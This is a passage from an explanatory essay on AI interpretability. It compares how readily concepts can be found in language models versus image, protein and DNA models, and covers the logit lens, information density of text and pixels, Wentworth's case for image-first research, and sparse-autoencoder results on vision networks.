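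A late version from this run also responded poorly to steering, in which the researchers turned concepts up by hand. On a scale from 0 to 2, steering scored slightly higher than asking for the concept in the prompt on how much the concept appeared in the text (1.07 compared with 0.91), but much lower on writing quality (0.97 compared with 1.59). Steering worked less well for rarer concepts, and about a third never became active at any strength. The researchers attribute this to the lack of steering during training, and they included steering when they trained the model on a further 150 billion tokens.

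The loss in ability seems moderate. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling scores within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much compute.

A forum post about the model, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The design partly answers this, since the output is the sum of the concepts' contributions and the remainder. But a concept can encode more than its label describes, as in Madsen and colleagues' example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The extra step also comes after the last ordinary layer, so the earlier layers could compute a decision using quite different concepts and convert it into labelled ones at the end. Madsen and colleagues claim only that people can trace the model's output to concepts,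 input words and similar training text, not that they can understand the whole model.

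## Why might text be easier to analyse than pixels?

A language model outputs words or pieces of words, so researchers can compare Steerling's concept labels with the words each concept promotes. A network that outputs pixels provides no list of words for this comparison. Readable outputs are one reason to think text is easier to analyse, but the argument often starts with how much of the data is about things a person would name.

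### Bits in a picture and bits in a caption

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three 8-bit brightness values per pixel, or 1,204,224 bits in total. A 20-token caption from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens takes 20 × log₂ 50,000, or about 312 bits. The image is nearly 4,000 times larger, yet a caption such as "a heron standing in a shallow river" may cover most of what someone would remember of the image.

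Raw size exaggerates the difference, because neighbouring pixels are usually similar and a good model can predict much of each one from the others. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) gives a better figure, using diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into an image by removing a little of the noise at a time. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 colour photographs, the model with the best-looking samples needed 3.75 bits per brightness value instead of 8. The first 1.78 bits described the image to within an average error of about one step on a scale from 0 to 255. The other 1.97 bits, 53% of the total, corrected that error, which is too small to see.

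The first 1.78 bits also include a lot of texture, since large shapes appear early in the process and fine details appear last. *Generative Latent Video Compression* (2025) likewise describes diffusion models as using relatively few bits to represent what an image shows and more to make it look real.

An image's category accounts for very little of its information by comparison. A CIFAR-10 image takes 11,520 bits, at 3.75 bits for each of its 3,072 values. Telling a perfect predictor which of the ten categories to expect saves at most log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, on average. That is 0.03% of the image but about 1% of the 312-bit caption. A real network can gain more than this by learning the categories, because ignoring them would make its predictions of many pixels slightly worse. Even so, a pixel predictor mostly has to model texture and noise.

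*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this difference by adapting a training method from language to images. BERT, an older language model, learned by filling in hidden words, typically 15% of a text. The image version cuts each picture into 196 patches, hides some at random and trains a network to fill in the missing pixels. It worked well with 75% of the patches hidden. When few patches are missing, a network can fill the gaps by continuing the colours and lines around them, without recognising anything. Filling in even a few missing words seems to require much more understanding.

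The researchers tested what the network had learned by training a simple classifier on its representations to name the object in a picture. The classifier was right 73.5% of the time when 75% of the patches had been hidden during the network's training, and as little as 54.6% when fewer had been hidden. Hiding the same 75% in a regular grid, so that every missing patch touched a visible one, lowered the score to 66.0%, as their explanation predicts. But hiding large blocks lowered it to 63.9%, so making the task harder doesn't always improve what the network learns.

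Compression results seem to contradict the idea that text is dense and images are repetitive. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2023) compared language models with ordinary compression programs such as gzip. A language model can compress files because data to which it assigns a high probability can be encoded in few bits. Here are the compressed sizes as a share of the original, for data split into 2,048-byte pieces.

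| | Wikipedia text | greyscale photographs | recorded speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 48.1% | 68.6% | 38.5% |
| Chinchilla 70B, a language model | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

(The abstract gives lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% on photographs and 16.4% on speech.) Images don't shrink the most, despite being so repetitive, because these methods have to preserve the noise, which can't be compressed. A network that fills in patches needs only the broad outlines. Chinchilla also leads on text partly because it was trained mainly on text. And gzip shrank speech more than text, so compressibility doesn't measure how much meaning data carry.

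Predicting pixels can still produce concepts, but it takes a lot of computation. In *Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining*, Yan, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained networks to predict 32 by 32 images one pixel at a time. For a given amount of computation, the best ratio was over 400 training pixels per parameter, compared with about 20 training tokens per parameter for language models. A simple classifier using one network's activations could pick the correct category, out of 1,000, 46% of the time. Yan and colleagues project that reaching about 80% would take 10²⁴ operations, over 2,000 times as many as He's method used for comparable results, though this projection goes far beyond the sizes they tested.

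Studies agree that vision needs more data than text, but they disagree on how that need grows. The Decoder reports that in the study by Meta and New York University, the need for visual data relative to text grew 14-fold between models of 1 billion and 100 billion parameters. Yan and colleagues found that at higher resolutions it is better to increase model size much faster than the amount of data.

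These difficulties all arise during training. A trained image network may have discarded most of the noise, and the person studying it doesn't have to predict any pixels. So the density argument is a better explanation for why concepts are easier to learn from text than for why they should be easier to find afterwards. The learning advantage also depends on the subject. *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* reports that video models learned visual puzzles and route planning from less data than a language model did, when each was given the tasks in its own format.

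Raw pixels are also a poor comparison, because most current image models don't work on them. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, trained one network to shrink images and drop details that people can't see, then trained a diffusion model on the shrunken versions. Other systems convert images into codes from a fixed list. One widely used version turns a 256 by 256 pixel image into 256 codes, each chosen from 1,024 possibilities, so the image takes 2,560 bits, only about eight times as many as the caption. Both the codes and the caption lose some of the image.

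### Do pieces of pictures act like words?

Researchers can make a first guess at what a feature means from a token such as "sparrow", but not from a single pixel, which might belong to a cat, a car or the sky. *From Tokens to Spaces*, a short personal essay, adds that an object's appearance changes smoothly with angle, size and lighting, so no fixed pattern of pixels stands for a sparrow. The codes in current image models might differ from pixels in this respect, since they form a vocabulary and could have taken on meanings during training.

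*Analyzing The Language of Visual Tokens* (Chan, Corona and colleagues, 2024) tested this with five visual tokenizers. Each tokenizer learns a list of typical patterns and replaces every region of an image with the number of the closest pattern. Reading the numbers row by row gives something like a sentence, which the paper compared with captions in up to 36 languages.

The visual tokens had an entropy of 10.7 bits each, compared with 8.9 for text, so they were harder to guess. These averages depend partly on vocabulary size. The difference is clearer with a Huffman code, which saves space by giving common tokens short codes. It saved 34.9% on text but only 2.9% on images. A language has a few very common words and many rare ones, while the visual tokenizers used their patterns almost evenly. Nearly the whole visual vocabulary appeared within the first hundred images.

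Chan and colleagues conclude that visual tokens typically represent parts of objects, such as a wheel, rather than whole objects or smaller details, but their evidence is thin. Guessing the most likely part from a visual token was right only 4–7% of the time, compared with about 2–4% for whole objects and for smaller details. For all five tokenizers, knowing the token also reduced uncertainty about the label less for parts than for whole objects or smaller details.

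The researchers then fitted the same simple kind of grammar to captions and to images. The grammar left about as much uncertainty over each caption token as a choice among 25 equally likely options, compared with 595 to 739 options for each image token. Some of this gap may come from laying an image out as a line of tokens, which can put a bird's head many tokens away from its body. A grammar that allows links between tokens to cross might suit images better.

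Later work makes visual tokens look somewhat more meaningful. Fan, Tong and colleagues, in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, studied language models that accept images and found that about 60% of the visual tokens carried useful information, including objects, colours and printed text. Removing the rest did no harm. *Subobject-level Image Tokenization* replaced the usual patches with irregular pieces smaller than an object. Models trained on these pieces learned faster and generalised better with fewer tokens.

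*Language-Statistical Analysis of Neural Audio Codec Tokens* (2026) cites a finding that visual tokens roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the second most common word appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on. Tokenizers that followed the law more closely also did better on later tasks. Chan and colleagues' abstract also describes visual tokens as Zipfian, but in their results single tokens fitted the law badly, and only sequences of three or more came close. Better tokenizers will probably narrow the gap with text, though none of these results shows that a visual token has a meaning a person could look up.

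Tokens in text are often only pieces of words. Common tokenizers start with characters and repeatedly merge the pairs that occur together most often, so they split text by frequency rather than meaning. Suppose a tokenizer splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". The model receives three code numbers instead of letters, so it can count the r's only if it has learned how each token is spelled. Arithmetic has similar problems. If the tokenizer splits 1234 into "123" and "4", then "123" stands for 1,230 in that number but for 123 on its own. A researcher who found a feature for "123" would have to check whether it represented 1,230, 123 or only the token.

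Delétang and colleagues treat tokenisation as a first round of compression, which makes text tokens more like image codes than they appear. They trained small models on Wikipedia with different vocabularies. The largest model, with 38 million parameters, compressed text best when it read single characters. It reduced the text to 6.4% of its original size, compared with 9.0% for a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens. The smallest model did better with the large vocabulary. A letter carries about as little meaning as a pixel, so at this scale a network can learn text well without meaningful units. Longer tokens fit more text into a model's limited input and make that input easier for researchers to label.

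Even when a token is a whole word, its meaning may depend on the words around it. In "kicked the bucket", a feature that activates on "bucket" may represent death. An author's belief that rutabagas are sentient can affect every sentence of an article without being tied to any one token. Readable tokens therefore help most with interpreting features close to single words. They help much less with beliefs, plans and tone, which may matter more for finding out whether a model is deceptive.

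### Reading a model halfway through

Researchers can use a language model's own last step to convert its intermediate activations into words. This method, the logit lens, comes from a 2020 post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist.

1. Run the model on a text, such as "The penguin is a flightless", and copy the activation h from a middle layer at the last token.
2. Rescale h in the way the model rescales its final activation.
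3. Take the dot product of the result with the vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score s, called a logit.
4. Turn the scores into probabilities that add up to 1, using p(token) = exp(s) / (sum of exp(s) over all tokens).

Repeating this at every layer shows how the prediction develops. Suppose the vocabulary contained only "bird", "fish" and "plane", and layer 10 gave them scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If layer 20 gave scores of 5, 1 and 0, the probability of "bird" would rise to 0.98.

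The logit lens works because each layer adds its results to a running total, so the activation in a middle layer is like a draft of the final one. But a model may store information differently in its early layers, and then the lens produces nonsense. A later version, the tuned lens, trains a correction for each layer. The Jacobian lens, which found "spider" in the question about legs, instead calculates how each layer's activations affect the final ones.

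The logit lens gives a top-scoring word for any list of numbers, even a random one, so a readable word still needs a causal test. It also shows only what the model is likely to write next, so it may miss things the model represents but isn't about to name, such as the tone of a conversation or the language of a passage. Natural language autoencoders can describe more than single tokens, but their descriptions sometimes include made-up details.

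Image models have a partial counterpart. At each stage of removing noise, a diffusion model has an estimate of the finished picture:

x̂ = (x − √(1 − a) × ε) / √a

Here x is the noisy image, ε is the model's guess at the noise in it, and a, which is between 0 and 1, is higher when more of the original image remains. Researchers can look at this estimate, and *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* shows large shapes emerging before details. A picture can also show whether a dog is biting a man or the reverse, which a list of active words can't.

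But these are stages in making a picture, not layers of the network. The estimate also shows only what the model is about to draw. You can't tell from the picture whether the model represents a brown shape in a tree as an owl, a nest or a patch of brown.

Researchers may be able to describe in words how a model represents an image if the model handles both images and text. *LatentLens* found that most visual tokens inside language models end up resembling the model's representations of words. So text's advantage seems to come from having a vocabulary at the output, even when the input is an image. However, these models learned from text before they learned to use images, so the result may not apply to a network that has only processed pixels.

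### A probability for every answer

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Yann LeCun has long argued that nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame of a video. There are 256¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ possible frames of 224 by 224 pixels, a number with more than 362,000 digits. A network that has to predict a single frame instead does badly whenever the future is uncertain. Suppose a ball on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right. The prediction with the lowest average squared error shows a faint ball on both sides, which never happens.

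The number of possible frames can't be the whole problem. There are also about 10⁹⁴ possible 20-token captions, and no language model lists them all. It predicts one token at a time and multiplies the probabilities:

P(x₁, …, x_n) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_n | x₁, …, x_{n−1})

Yan and colleagues do this with pixels, giving a probability to each possible value of the next one. It takes a lot of computation, since a 128 by 128 image needs 16,384 predictions in a row, but it works. Diffusion models avoid the faint double ball in another way, by producing one possible picture at a time. LeCun's argument is more convincing as an objection to waste, because a model that predicts every pixel has to use much of its capacity on unpredictable details, such as the movement of leaves.

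His remedy is to predict representations instead of pixels, using the networks known as JEPAs. One encoder, E₁, turns the visible part of a scene, x, into a representation. Another, E₂, does the same for a hidden or future part, y. A third network, the predictor P, tries to get from the first representation to the second, and training reduces the squared distance between its prediction and the real one:

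‖P(E₁(x)) − E₂(y)‖²

The encoders can then leave out the leaves and keep the ball. They could also leave out everything, because the error is zero when every representation is a list of zeros. Designers therefore have to add something that keeps the representations informative.

A JEPA discards much of the noise, which helps with density, but its predictions are harder to read than a language model's because they are neither words nor pictures. Researchers would have to train a separate decoder to turn them into pictures, and then check whether a bird in the picture came from the JEPA's representation or was added by the decoder because birds often sit on branches in its training data.

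A list of probabilities also makes it easier to measure the effect of an experiment. If a researcher replaces "spider" with "ant" and the probability of "6" rises from 0.02 to 0.70, they can easily compare that rise with the effects of other swaps. With pictures, someone has to decide what counts as a large change. Shifting a photograph of a striped fence by one pixel can alter most of its pixel values without changing what it shows, while removing a distant bird alters only a few.

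Text doesn't avoid this problem entirely, because there are many ways to write the same answer. "A bird" and "It's a bird" begin with different tokens, so the model may give each a low probability even if it is almost certain the answer is a bird. Some image networks also have convenient outputs. A classifier takes in pixels but gives a probability for each of a fixed set of named categories, so researchers can measure how a change inside the network affects the probability of "heron" without comparing two pictures.

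## Should interpretability start from images instead?

Researchers first traced circuits in image classifiers, which also have named categories. Chris Olah and colleagues published a series of articles on the classifier InceptionV1 in 2020 and 2021. John Wentworth expects different minds to share abstractions, but he calls the field's current focus on language models a mistake and thinks interpretability research should mostly go back to images.

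### Why the early image networks were readable

InceptionV1's car neuron responded to windows in the upper part of a region and wheels in the lower part. Another circuit had separate paths for left-facing and right-facing dog heads, which merged into a neuron that responded to either. Anyone can check explanations like these by eye, for example by seeing that cars have windows above their wheels.

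The researchers could also make a picture of what a neuron responded to. This method, feature visualization, starts from random noise. Software calculates how the neuron's activation a would change with each brightness value x in the picture, and nudges all the values in the direction that raises it:

x ← x + η × ∂a/∂x

Here η is the size of the step. After many steps the noise may turn into something like a wheel. The method is harder to use on text, because no token lies a little way from "sparrow" in the direction of "wren". For a 20-token passage and a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about a million ways to replace a single token, and the best replacement may leave a passage that makes no sense.

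One forum commenter suspects that image networks seem easy to interpret mostly because people are so good at understanding pictures. The training task must have helped too. InceptionV1 learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories that people had chosen, and 118 of them were kinds of dog, so its clear neurons for dogs' heads are not very surprising. The same categories can also limit a network. Sonia Joseph, who researches vision models, describes a classifier with these categories that labelled a picture of children playing with a lion "abaya", a kind of robe.

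Even InceptionV1 had some neurons that were hard to interpret, including one that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Olah's team later studied CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. Its early layers resembled those of other vision models, but the neurons in its last layers were far more abstract, and some responded to words written in the picture. People's words helped train both networks, as labels for InceptionV1 and captions for CLIP. The contrast between readable neurons in image models and hard-to-interpret ones in early language models is therefore weak evidence that images are a better place to start.

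### People, dogs and the words for them

Wentworth's reasons don't depend on that contrast. In a 2024 update on his research plans, he says he wants to know what kinds of patterns exist in the world and isn't much interested, at this stage, in the insides of networks for their own sake. He thinks nobody can say much about a network's representations without knowing what there is to represent. Sparse features are one kind of pattern, but he doubts they are the only one.

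For this purpose he wants data as close as possible to the physical world. Suppose a researcher finds a statistical link in a language model between the words "human" and "dog". This is a fact about writing, and what it implies about actual people and dogs is complicated. A researcher who studies an image generator has to start with lower-level patterns, such as edges and fur, and learns much about what makes up a dog before reaching the dog itself. A link between the human and dog parts of the image is then much closer to a fact about bodies, such as where a dog is likely to be when a person is in view.

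Photographs also distort the world. Suppose a dog spends a tenth of its time next to its owner, and people are five times as likely to photograph the dog when its owner is there. Then the owner is there in 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.9), or 36%, of the pictures, so a network trained on them would greatly overestimate how often the dog is next to its owner. But each picture records where one dog was at one moment, while a sentence about a dog may come from a joke or a novel. Wentworth only needs the step from pixels to the world to be easier than the step from words to the world, and for dogs it probably is.

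A commenter on the update replies that what a network learns about doesn't matter much for most current interpretability research. Researchers want to know when networks divide their work among separate modules, how they correct errors in their own activations, and how they learn from examples in a prompt. The answers should be roughly the same in any rich domain. The commenter wouldn't trust results from a completely made-up domain, but photographs and internet text both reflect the structure of the real world, so findings about one should mostly carry over to the other.

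The field's history only partly supports this. Superposition seems to occur in both image and language models, but studying single neurons worked much better on image models, so a method can depend on the domain even if the underlying laws don't.

The commenter also considers that text might lead researchers to confuse the concepts a network has built with the human concepts already present in its tokens, but couldn't think of a current project where this would be a real concern. Work with sparse autoencoders may be one, since they found features with good labels even in random networks.

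Wentworth answers that he cares whether an AI kills all the physical humans, not whether something somewhere writes that it will. The commenter objects that interpretability is nowhere near being able to tell. Wentworth agrees and thinks this is the problem. Researchers can discuss what is inside a network but have trouble connecting it to the things in the environment that it represents. He blames much of this difficulty on the focus on language models and expects the connection to be far easier to make with images.

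### Is text cleaner?

Another commenter thinks Wentworth has this backwards, because images are messier than text. An image is a grid of coloured dots that shows a three-dimensional scene from one camera angle. Text corresponds much more naturally to the concepts people understand. People reason about a room with thoughts like "that is a chair", not "those pixels are what a chair looks like from here in this light", and in text the step from pixels to concepts has already been done.

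Wentworth replies that the preprocessing is one of the main things researchers need to understand, and arguably the main one. People have already separated the chair from the floor and the table before they write about it. A language model can learn from their writing that chairs have legs, but the writing contains little about how people group a patch of brown, a shadow and four thin lines into one object.

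A related argument in the discussion is that many of people's simplest and most robust concepts are nouns, which tokens already name, so finding them in a language model is uninteresting. This goes too far, since the question that activated Claude's direction for "spider" never used the word. But the question did contain the words "animal" and "webs", and the example doesn't show how anything learns to pick out animals or webs in the first place, which is what Wentworth wants to know.

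One participant thinks that getting from the physical world to pixels is less messy than getting from the physical world to text, but messier than getting from human concepts to text. If so, the two sides can both be right about their own goals. Text is a more direct way to find human concepts in a network or to study how networks work in general, but it leaves out the hardest part of learning how a network's contents relate to physical things. The commenter who thinks the domain doesn't matter much concedes that language models seem less suitable for studying what makes up a person or a dog, but thinks there are good ways to make progress on interpretability without answering that question first.

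Whether interpretability should start from images depends mainly on whether safety work needs the link to the physical world early on, and for some purposes it may not. Deception, for example, has no characteristic shape or colour, and researchers could compare what a model represents with what it writes without knowing how pixels make up a face. The link matters more when a model acts. A model told to delete the old backups might have a good concept of "old" and still delete the wrong files because it is mistaken about which files the words refer to.

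Wentworth also worries that discoveries about today's language models may not be useful for later ones. If a much larger reasoning model in effect simulates a whole society of people talking to each other, its tokens will relate very differently to its effects on the world. An explanation of how a simpler model chooses its next word might then be true of the larger model but of little use. Research on image generators could have the same problem, unless it reveals something about the world that any capable network would have to represent.

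### Smaller models with known answers

There is also a practical case for images that doesn't depend on any of this. The commenter who coined "frobnoloid" made this case in the 2024 discussion of *Laying the Foundations for Vision and Multimodal Mechanistic Interpretability & Open Problems*, which Joseph wrote with Neel Nanda.

Image models are much smaller than language models that do comparably impressive things, so there is less to explain. The commenter cites Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator that is tiny by the standards of language models. The part that compresses and reconstructs images is smaller still, and the commenter thinks coming close to understanding even that part would be a huge deal.

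Researchers also often know exactly what an image model's output should be. For example, a network that compresses and restores pictures should return the picture it received, so if a pixel with a brightness of 140 comes back as 133, the error is 7. With a language model, nobody knows the correct probability of "bird" after most sentences. If a component raises that probability from 0.60 to 0.70, researchers can judge that the increase makes sense, but not whether 0.65 would have been better, so they tend to ignore the finer details of what the model is doing.

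Some networks store a single three-dimensional scene in their parameters. Researchers can build a scene of any complexity with modelling software, train a network on pictures of it, and check the network's output for any point against the original. They can do something similar with text by inventing the process that produces it, as Andreas did with his encyclopedia, but he trained a small network for the experiment. The commenter argues that researchers can check some image models built for practical use against known answers too.

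Small models may not be the right ones to practise on. In the discussion of Wentworth's update, one participant has heard that more techniques work on larger and smarter language models, while another would weakly bet that larger models are harder to interpret. A third argues that if large models are the ones that matter and tools work better on them, people should test their tools there, even though small models are easier to interpret. Someone else suggests that Wentworth try his ideas on absurdly oversized image models, in case scale makes the concepts less muddled. This would give up the advantage of small models but keep the known answers.

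The frobnoloid commenter's other reason for studying images is to give researchers practice with concepts that have no names. Photographers, painters and lighting experts have words for some of what an image generator does, but the commenter keeps noticing abilities in the pictures that are hard to describe. Researchers who have to work without familiar labels might develop better ways to describe the unfamiliar parts of language models too.

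Joseph goes further, suggesting that language may be the special case and other kinds of data the general one, as school algebra is a special case of abstract algebra. English is only one way to divide up what people perceive, and people keep inventing new divisions, as wine tasters did when they began talking about "mouthfeel". An AI with other senses might divide the world in ways that no human language does. Joseph thinks DINO, which learns from pictures alone, may be free of some human biases but also harder to understand than CLIP.

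This argument supports the claim that language is easier to interpret. Joseph accepts that text gives researchers an advantage because people have already sorted the world into words, which is partly why she wants to study other kinds of data. If advanced AI systems rely heavily on those other kinds, methods that work only on text won't be enough.

Others in the 2024 discussion doubt that this is urgent. One compares it to studying how to build fusion plants in each country. Many countries will eventually need them, but there is little point in such studies while the main obstacle is getting a plant to work anywhere. Another finds it odd to call work on other kinds of data crucial when this kind of interpretability hasn't yet done anything really useful in any domain. Both objections depend on the hard problems being much the same in every domain. If they are, researchers should work wherever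 those problems are easiest to solve, which could still be images.

Progress so far can't settle whether language or image models are easier to interpret, because language models have had much more attention. Joseph pointed out in 2024 that language research could build on findings from many groups, while vision research could not. In *Prisma*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) still blamed slow progress in vision on a lack of accessible software and trained models, and released a toolkit that gives researchers access to more than 75 models in a common format.

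### An image editor built on natural latents

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell tried to put the case for images into practice. In late 2023 and early 2024, they spent three to four months on an image editor based on natural latents. These are variables that can be inferred from many parts of a system separately and that explain the connections between those parts. They looked inside a standard image generator for natural latents that a user could change.

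Such an editor might, for example, find a variable for the direction of the light in a photograph. A tree's shadow and the shading on a wall each reveal this direction, and it explains why the two agree. By changing it, the user could move every shadow at once instead of repainting them one by one. Editors that change a network's internal variables already existed, but Wentworth and Lorell hoped that natural latents would match human concepts better and make the edits feel more natural.

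They tried the easiest and crudest approach at every step, to see how far it would get them. The editor didn't work very well. Wentworth regards the project as a fairly major mistake, mainly because they learned so little from its failure. The theory, their shortcuts or the network might have caused a bad edit, and it would be hard to tell which by looking at the picture. Evidently, an experiment can be uninformative even when the answers are known and the results are visible.

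The failure isn't strong evidence against the theory either, because Wentworth set a high standard. He had earlier tried to calculate natural abstractions in a small network that generated handwritten digits, and reported at the time that it worked quite well. He thinks the editor did about as well as that experiment, but this time he wanted specific edits, such as moving one person's head, rather than just any change that looked natural. Several weeks of applying natural latents to fluid flow had also produced nothing notable by the time of the update.

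Wentworth once wrote that if theory progressed faster than expected while practice lagged behind, the theory might be losing touch with reality. When a commenter reminded him of this two years later, he replied that putting the theory into practice had been about as hard as he expected.

In his 2025 update he still preferred networks trained on images or video, and he described this line of research as wide open. So far, the argument for starting from physical patterns rests mostly on theory. Much better evidence would be an image editor that could move one person's head without changing the rest of the picture, using variables chosen in advance from the theory. To persuade people who study language models, researchers would probably also have to use the same method to find something in a language model that those people had missed with their own tools.

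## What happens when the same tools are applied to images, proteins and DNA?

Sparse autoencoders rewrite a model's activity as a few features from a large dictionary. Most work with them has been on language models, but researchers have since trained them on image networks, an image generator, and models of proteins and DNA. If language models are easier to interpret because their tokens are readable, the method should work less well on these other kinds of data.

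Images and proteins test different parts of this idea. A patch of a photograph has no meaning anyone could look up, though people can see at once what the whole photograph shows. A protein is a string of units from a small alphabet, much like text, but people can't read it.

### Features in image networks

For their Prisma toolkit, Joseph and colleagues trained autoencoders on CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, and DINO, which learned from pictures alone. Each autoencoder had 49,152 features. In 11 of CLIP's 12 layers, the autoencoders reconstructed 99% of the variance for ordinary image patches, but they used roughly 760 to 1,010 active features per patch. Autoencoders for GPT-2 Small, an early language model, use 12 to 74 per token. In the remaining CLIP layer, the autoencoder used only 89 features per patch and reconstructed 72% of the variance.

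Joseph and colleagues suggest several explanations. An image patch may contain more information than a text token. It also covers more of the input, since CLIP splits a picture into about 50 patches while GPT-2 reads up to 1,024 tokens. With 500 active features on each patch, a picture has about 25,000, or about 24 per token when spread over 1,024 tokens. This adjustment seems generous, because there is no obvious reason to equate one picture with 1,024 tokens, and anyone studying a single patch would still have hundreds of features to read. Another possibility is that researchers developed the training methods for language models and haven't yet adapted them well to images.

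Later work gives some support to that last explanation. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an autoencoder with 32,000 features on DINOv2, a successor to DINO, using 1.4 million photographs. They required each feature's direction to be a weighted average of real activations, which makes the features more repeatable from run to run. With only 8 active features per token, the autoencoder reconstructed over 88% of the variance. DINOv2 is a different network, and 88% is less than 99%, but evidently an autoencoder doesn't always need hundreds of features per patch.

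The variance that an autoencoder fails to capture may not matter much. When Joseph and colleagues replaced one of CLIP's last-layer activations with a reconstruction that captured only 84% of its variance, CLIP performed slightly better. They suspect that the autoencoder removed noise.

Fel and colleagues also looked for the features that matter most in particular tasks. For recognising objects, these often included what they call "Elsewhere" features. One of them responds only when a picture contains a rabbit, but it responds to the parts of the picture that don't show the rabbit. It stops responding when the researchers cover the rabbit up. For outlining objects, the important features followed edges. For judging distance, they responded to converging lines, shadows or changes in texture.

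People can understand all of these once someone describes them, but a person who saw only the patches that activate an Elsewhere feature might label it "grass". The researchers found the better description by changing the picture and observing how the feature responded, which takes more work than reading a list of examples.

In *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents*, the interpretability company Goodfire trained an autoencoder with 10,240 features on one layer of SDXL-Turbo, an image generator with 3.5 billion parameters. To name a feature, the researchers turned it up while the model generated pictures from an empty prompt, then asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to label three of the pictures.

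Some features are very specific, such as those for Munch's *The Scream* and the Oval Office. Others represent actions. When the researchers added the feature for putting one's hands on one's face in distress, a monkey put its paws on its face and a Minecraft character did the same with its block-shaped arms. This is good causal evidence for the label, because the feature produced the action in a form that suited each character rather than just adding human hands.

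The labels were often misleading for features that represent a position, such as one that is active only along the top edge of an image. A picture can't show "the top edge" without showing something there, and the labelling model describes that thing instead of the position. Words have an advantage here because they can state a position or an absence directly. Still, Goodfire considers visual outputs easier to understand than other kinds, because people can inspect them quickly without specialist knowledge. It doesn't report how many of its labels were accurate or how well the features reconstruct the model's activations.

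### Does training on captions help?

SDXL-Turbo generates pictures from written prompts, so its training included words as well as pictures. Comparing CLIP with DINOv2 comes closer to isolating the effect of language, because both are image networks but only CLIP learned from captions.

In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained an autoencoder with 24,576 features on each of two vision models, CLIP and DINOv2. In CLIP they found a feature for Brazil, which responded to the country's flag, views of Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern at Copacabana beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. Another CLIP feature responded to accidents, in cartoons as well as photographs. The closest match for "Brazil" in DINOv2 also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but it responded most strongly to photographs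 of lamps.

The researchers found these examples by hand, and DINOv2's autoencoder may have missed a "Brazil" feature. But the result is plausible. A flag and a pavement pattern look nothing alike, and a network trained on captions can learn to group them because people write "Brazil" under both. This supports the inheritance claim more than the tractability claim, because it suggests that captions gave CLIP additional human concepts without suggesting that they made its concepts easier to find.

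DINOv2 also has features that are easy to name. When Stevens and colleagues suppressed its feature for sand, a classifier that labels the parts of a picture relabelled the sand as earth or water and kept most of its other labels unchanged.

Such networks also differ in ways other than captions. *Artificial Neural Networks Reveal a Cognitive Continuum Toward Human Abstraction* (Li, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) compared over 200 networks with people and macaques on three visual matching tasks. How closely a network matched people depended on its architecture, size and training method, as well as on whether it had learned from language.

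*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) made a more systematic comparison, measuring how well a verbal description predicts when a feature is active. One model, LLaVA, captioned each of 16 squares in a picture. A language model, Gemma, read the captions from five pictures together with the feature's activity in each square, and guessed what the feature represents. Gemma then used its guess to predict the feature's activity in ten more pictures, half of them chosen at random. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activity. It fell to about zero when the researchers shuffled the captions.

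Here are the scores for DINOv2 and for SigLIP, which learned from captions as CLIP did, averaged over three collections of photographs.

| Design of the autoencoder | DINOv2 (pictures only) | SigLIP (pictures and captions) |
|---|---|---|
| standard | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| TopK | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| matching pursuit | 0.39 | 0.29 |

DINOv2 scored higher in five of the nine comparisons behind these averages and SigLIP in four, so there is no sign that captions made features easier to describe overall. But the test may have missed an advantage for features like "Brazil", because the researchers told LLaVA to describe only textures, shapes and colours.

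The choice of autoencoder affected scores much more than the captions did. DINOv2's features scored about four times as high with one autoencoder design as with another, although the underlying network was the same.

### Finding words for patches

Researchers can also connect an image network to a language model and look for words inside the combined model. *LatentLens* (ICML, a major machine learning conference, 2026) paired each of three language models with each of three image networks, CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2. In these nine combinations, the researchers trained only a small connector, which turns the image network's output for each image patch into an input for the language model.

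Earlier methods, such as the logit lens, compare a patch's activation with one fixed vector for each token in the vocabulary. The embedding lens works in the same way but uses the vectors with which a language model reads tokens in. The new method uses words in context instead:

1. Run the language model on about 3 million short descriptions of pictures, and store its activations for the words at several layers.
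2. Take the language model's activation for a patch of a new picture.
3. Find the five stored activations that point in the most similar directions.
4. Return the words they came from, along with their sentences.

For an image patch showing part of a building, one match was the word "stories" from "building with many stories". The phrase shows that the word means floors, not tales, which a vocabulary entry alone couldn't do.

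Across these nine combinations and six existing models, the method found readable words for 68% of patches on average, compared with 32% for the embedding lens and 24% for the logit lens. One reason is that patches resemble the language model's intermediate representations of words, often those at layers 8 to 16, more than its input word vectors. The logit lens also shows likely next words, so it suggested "potato" for a patch showing the written word "couch".

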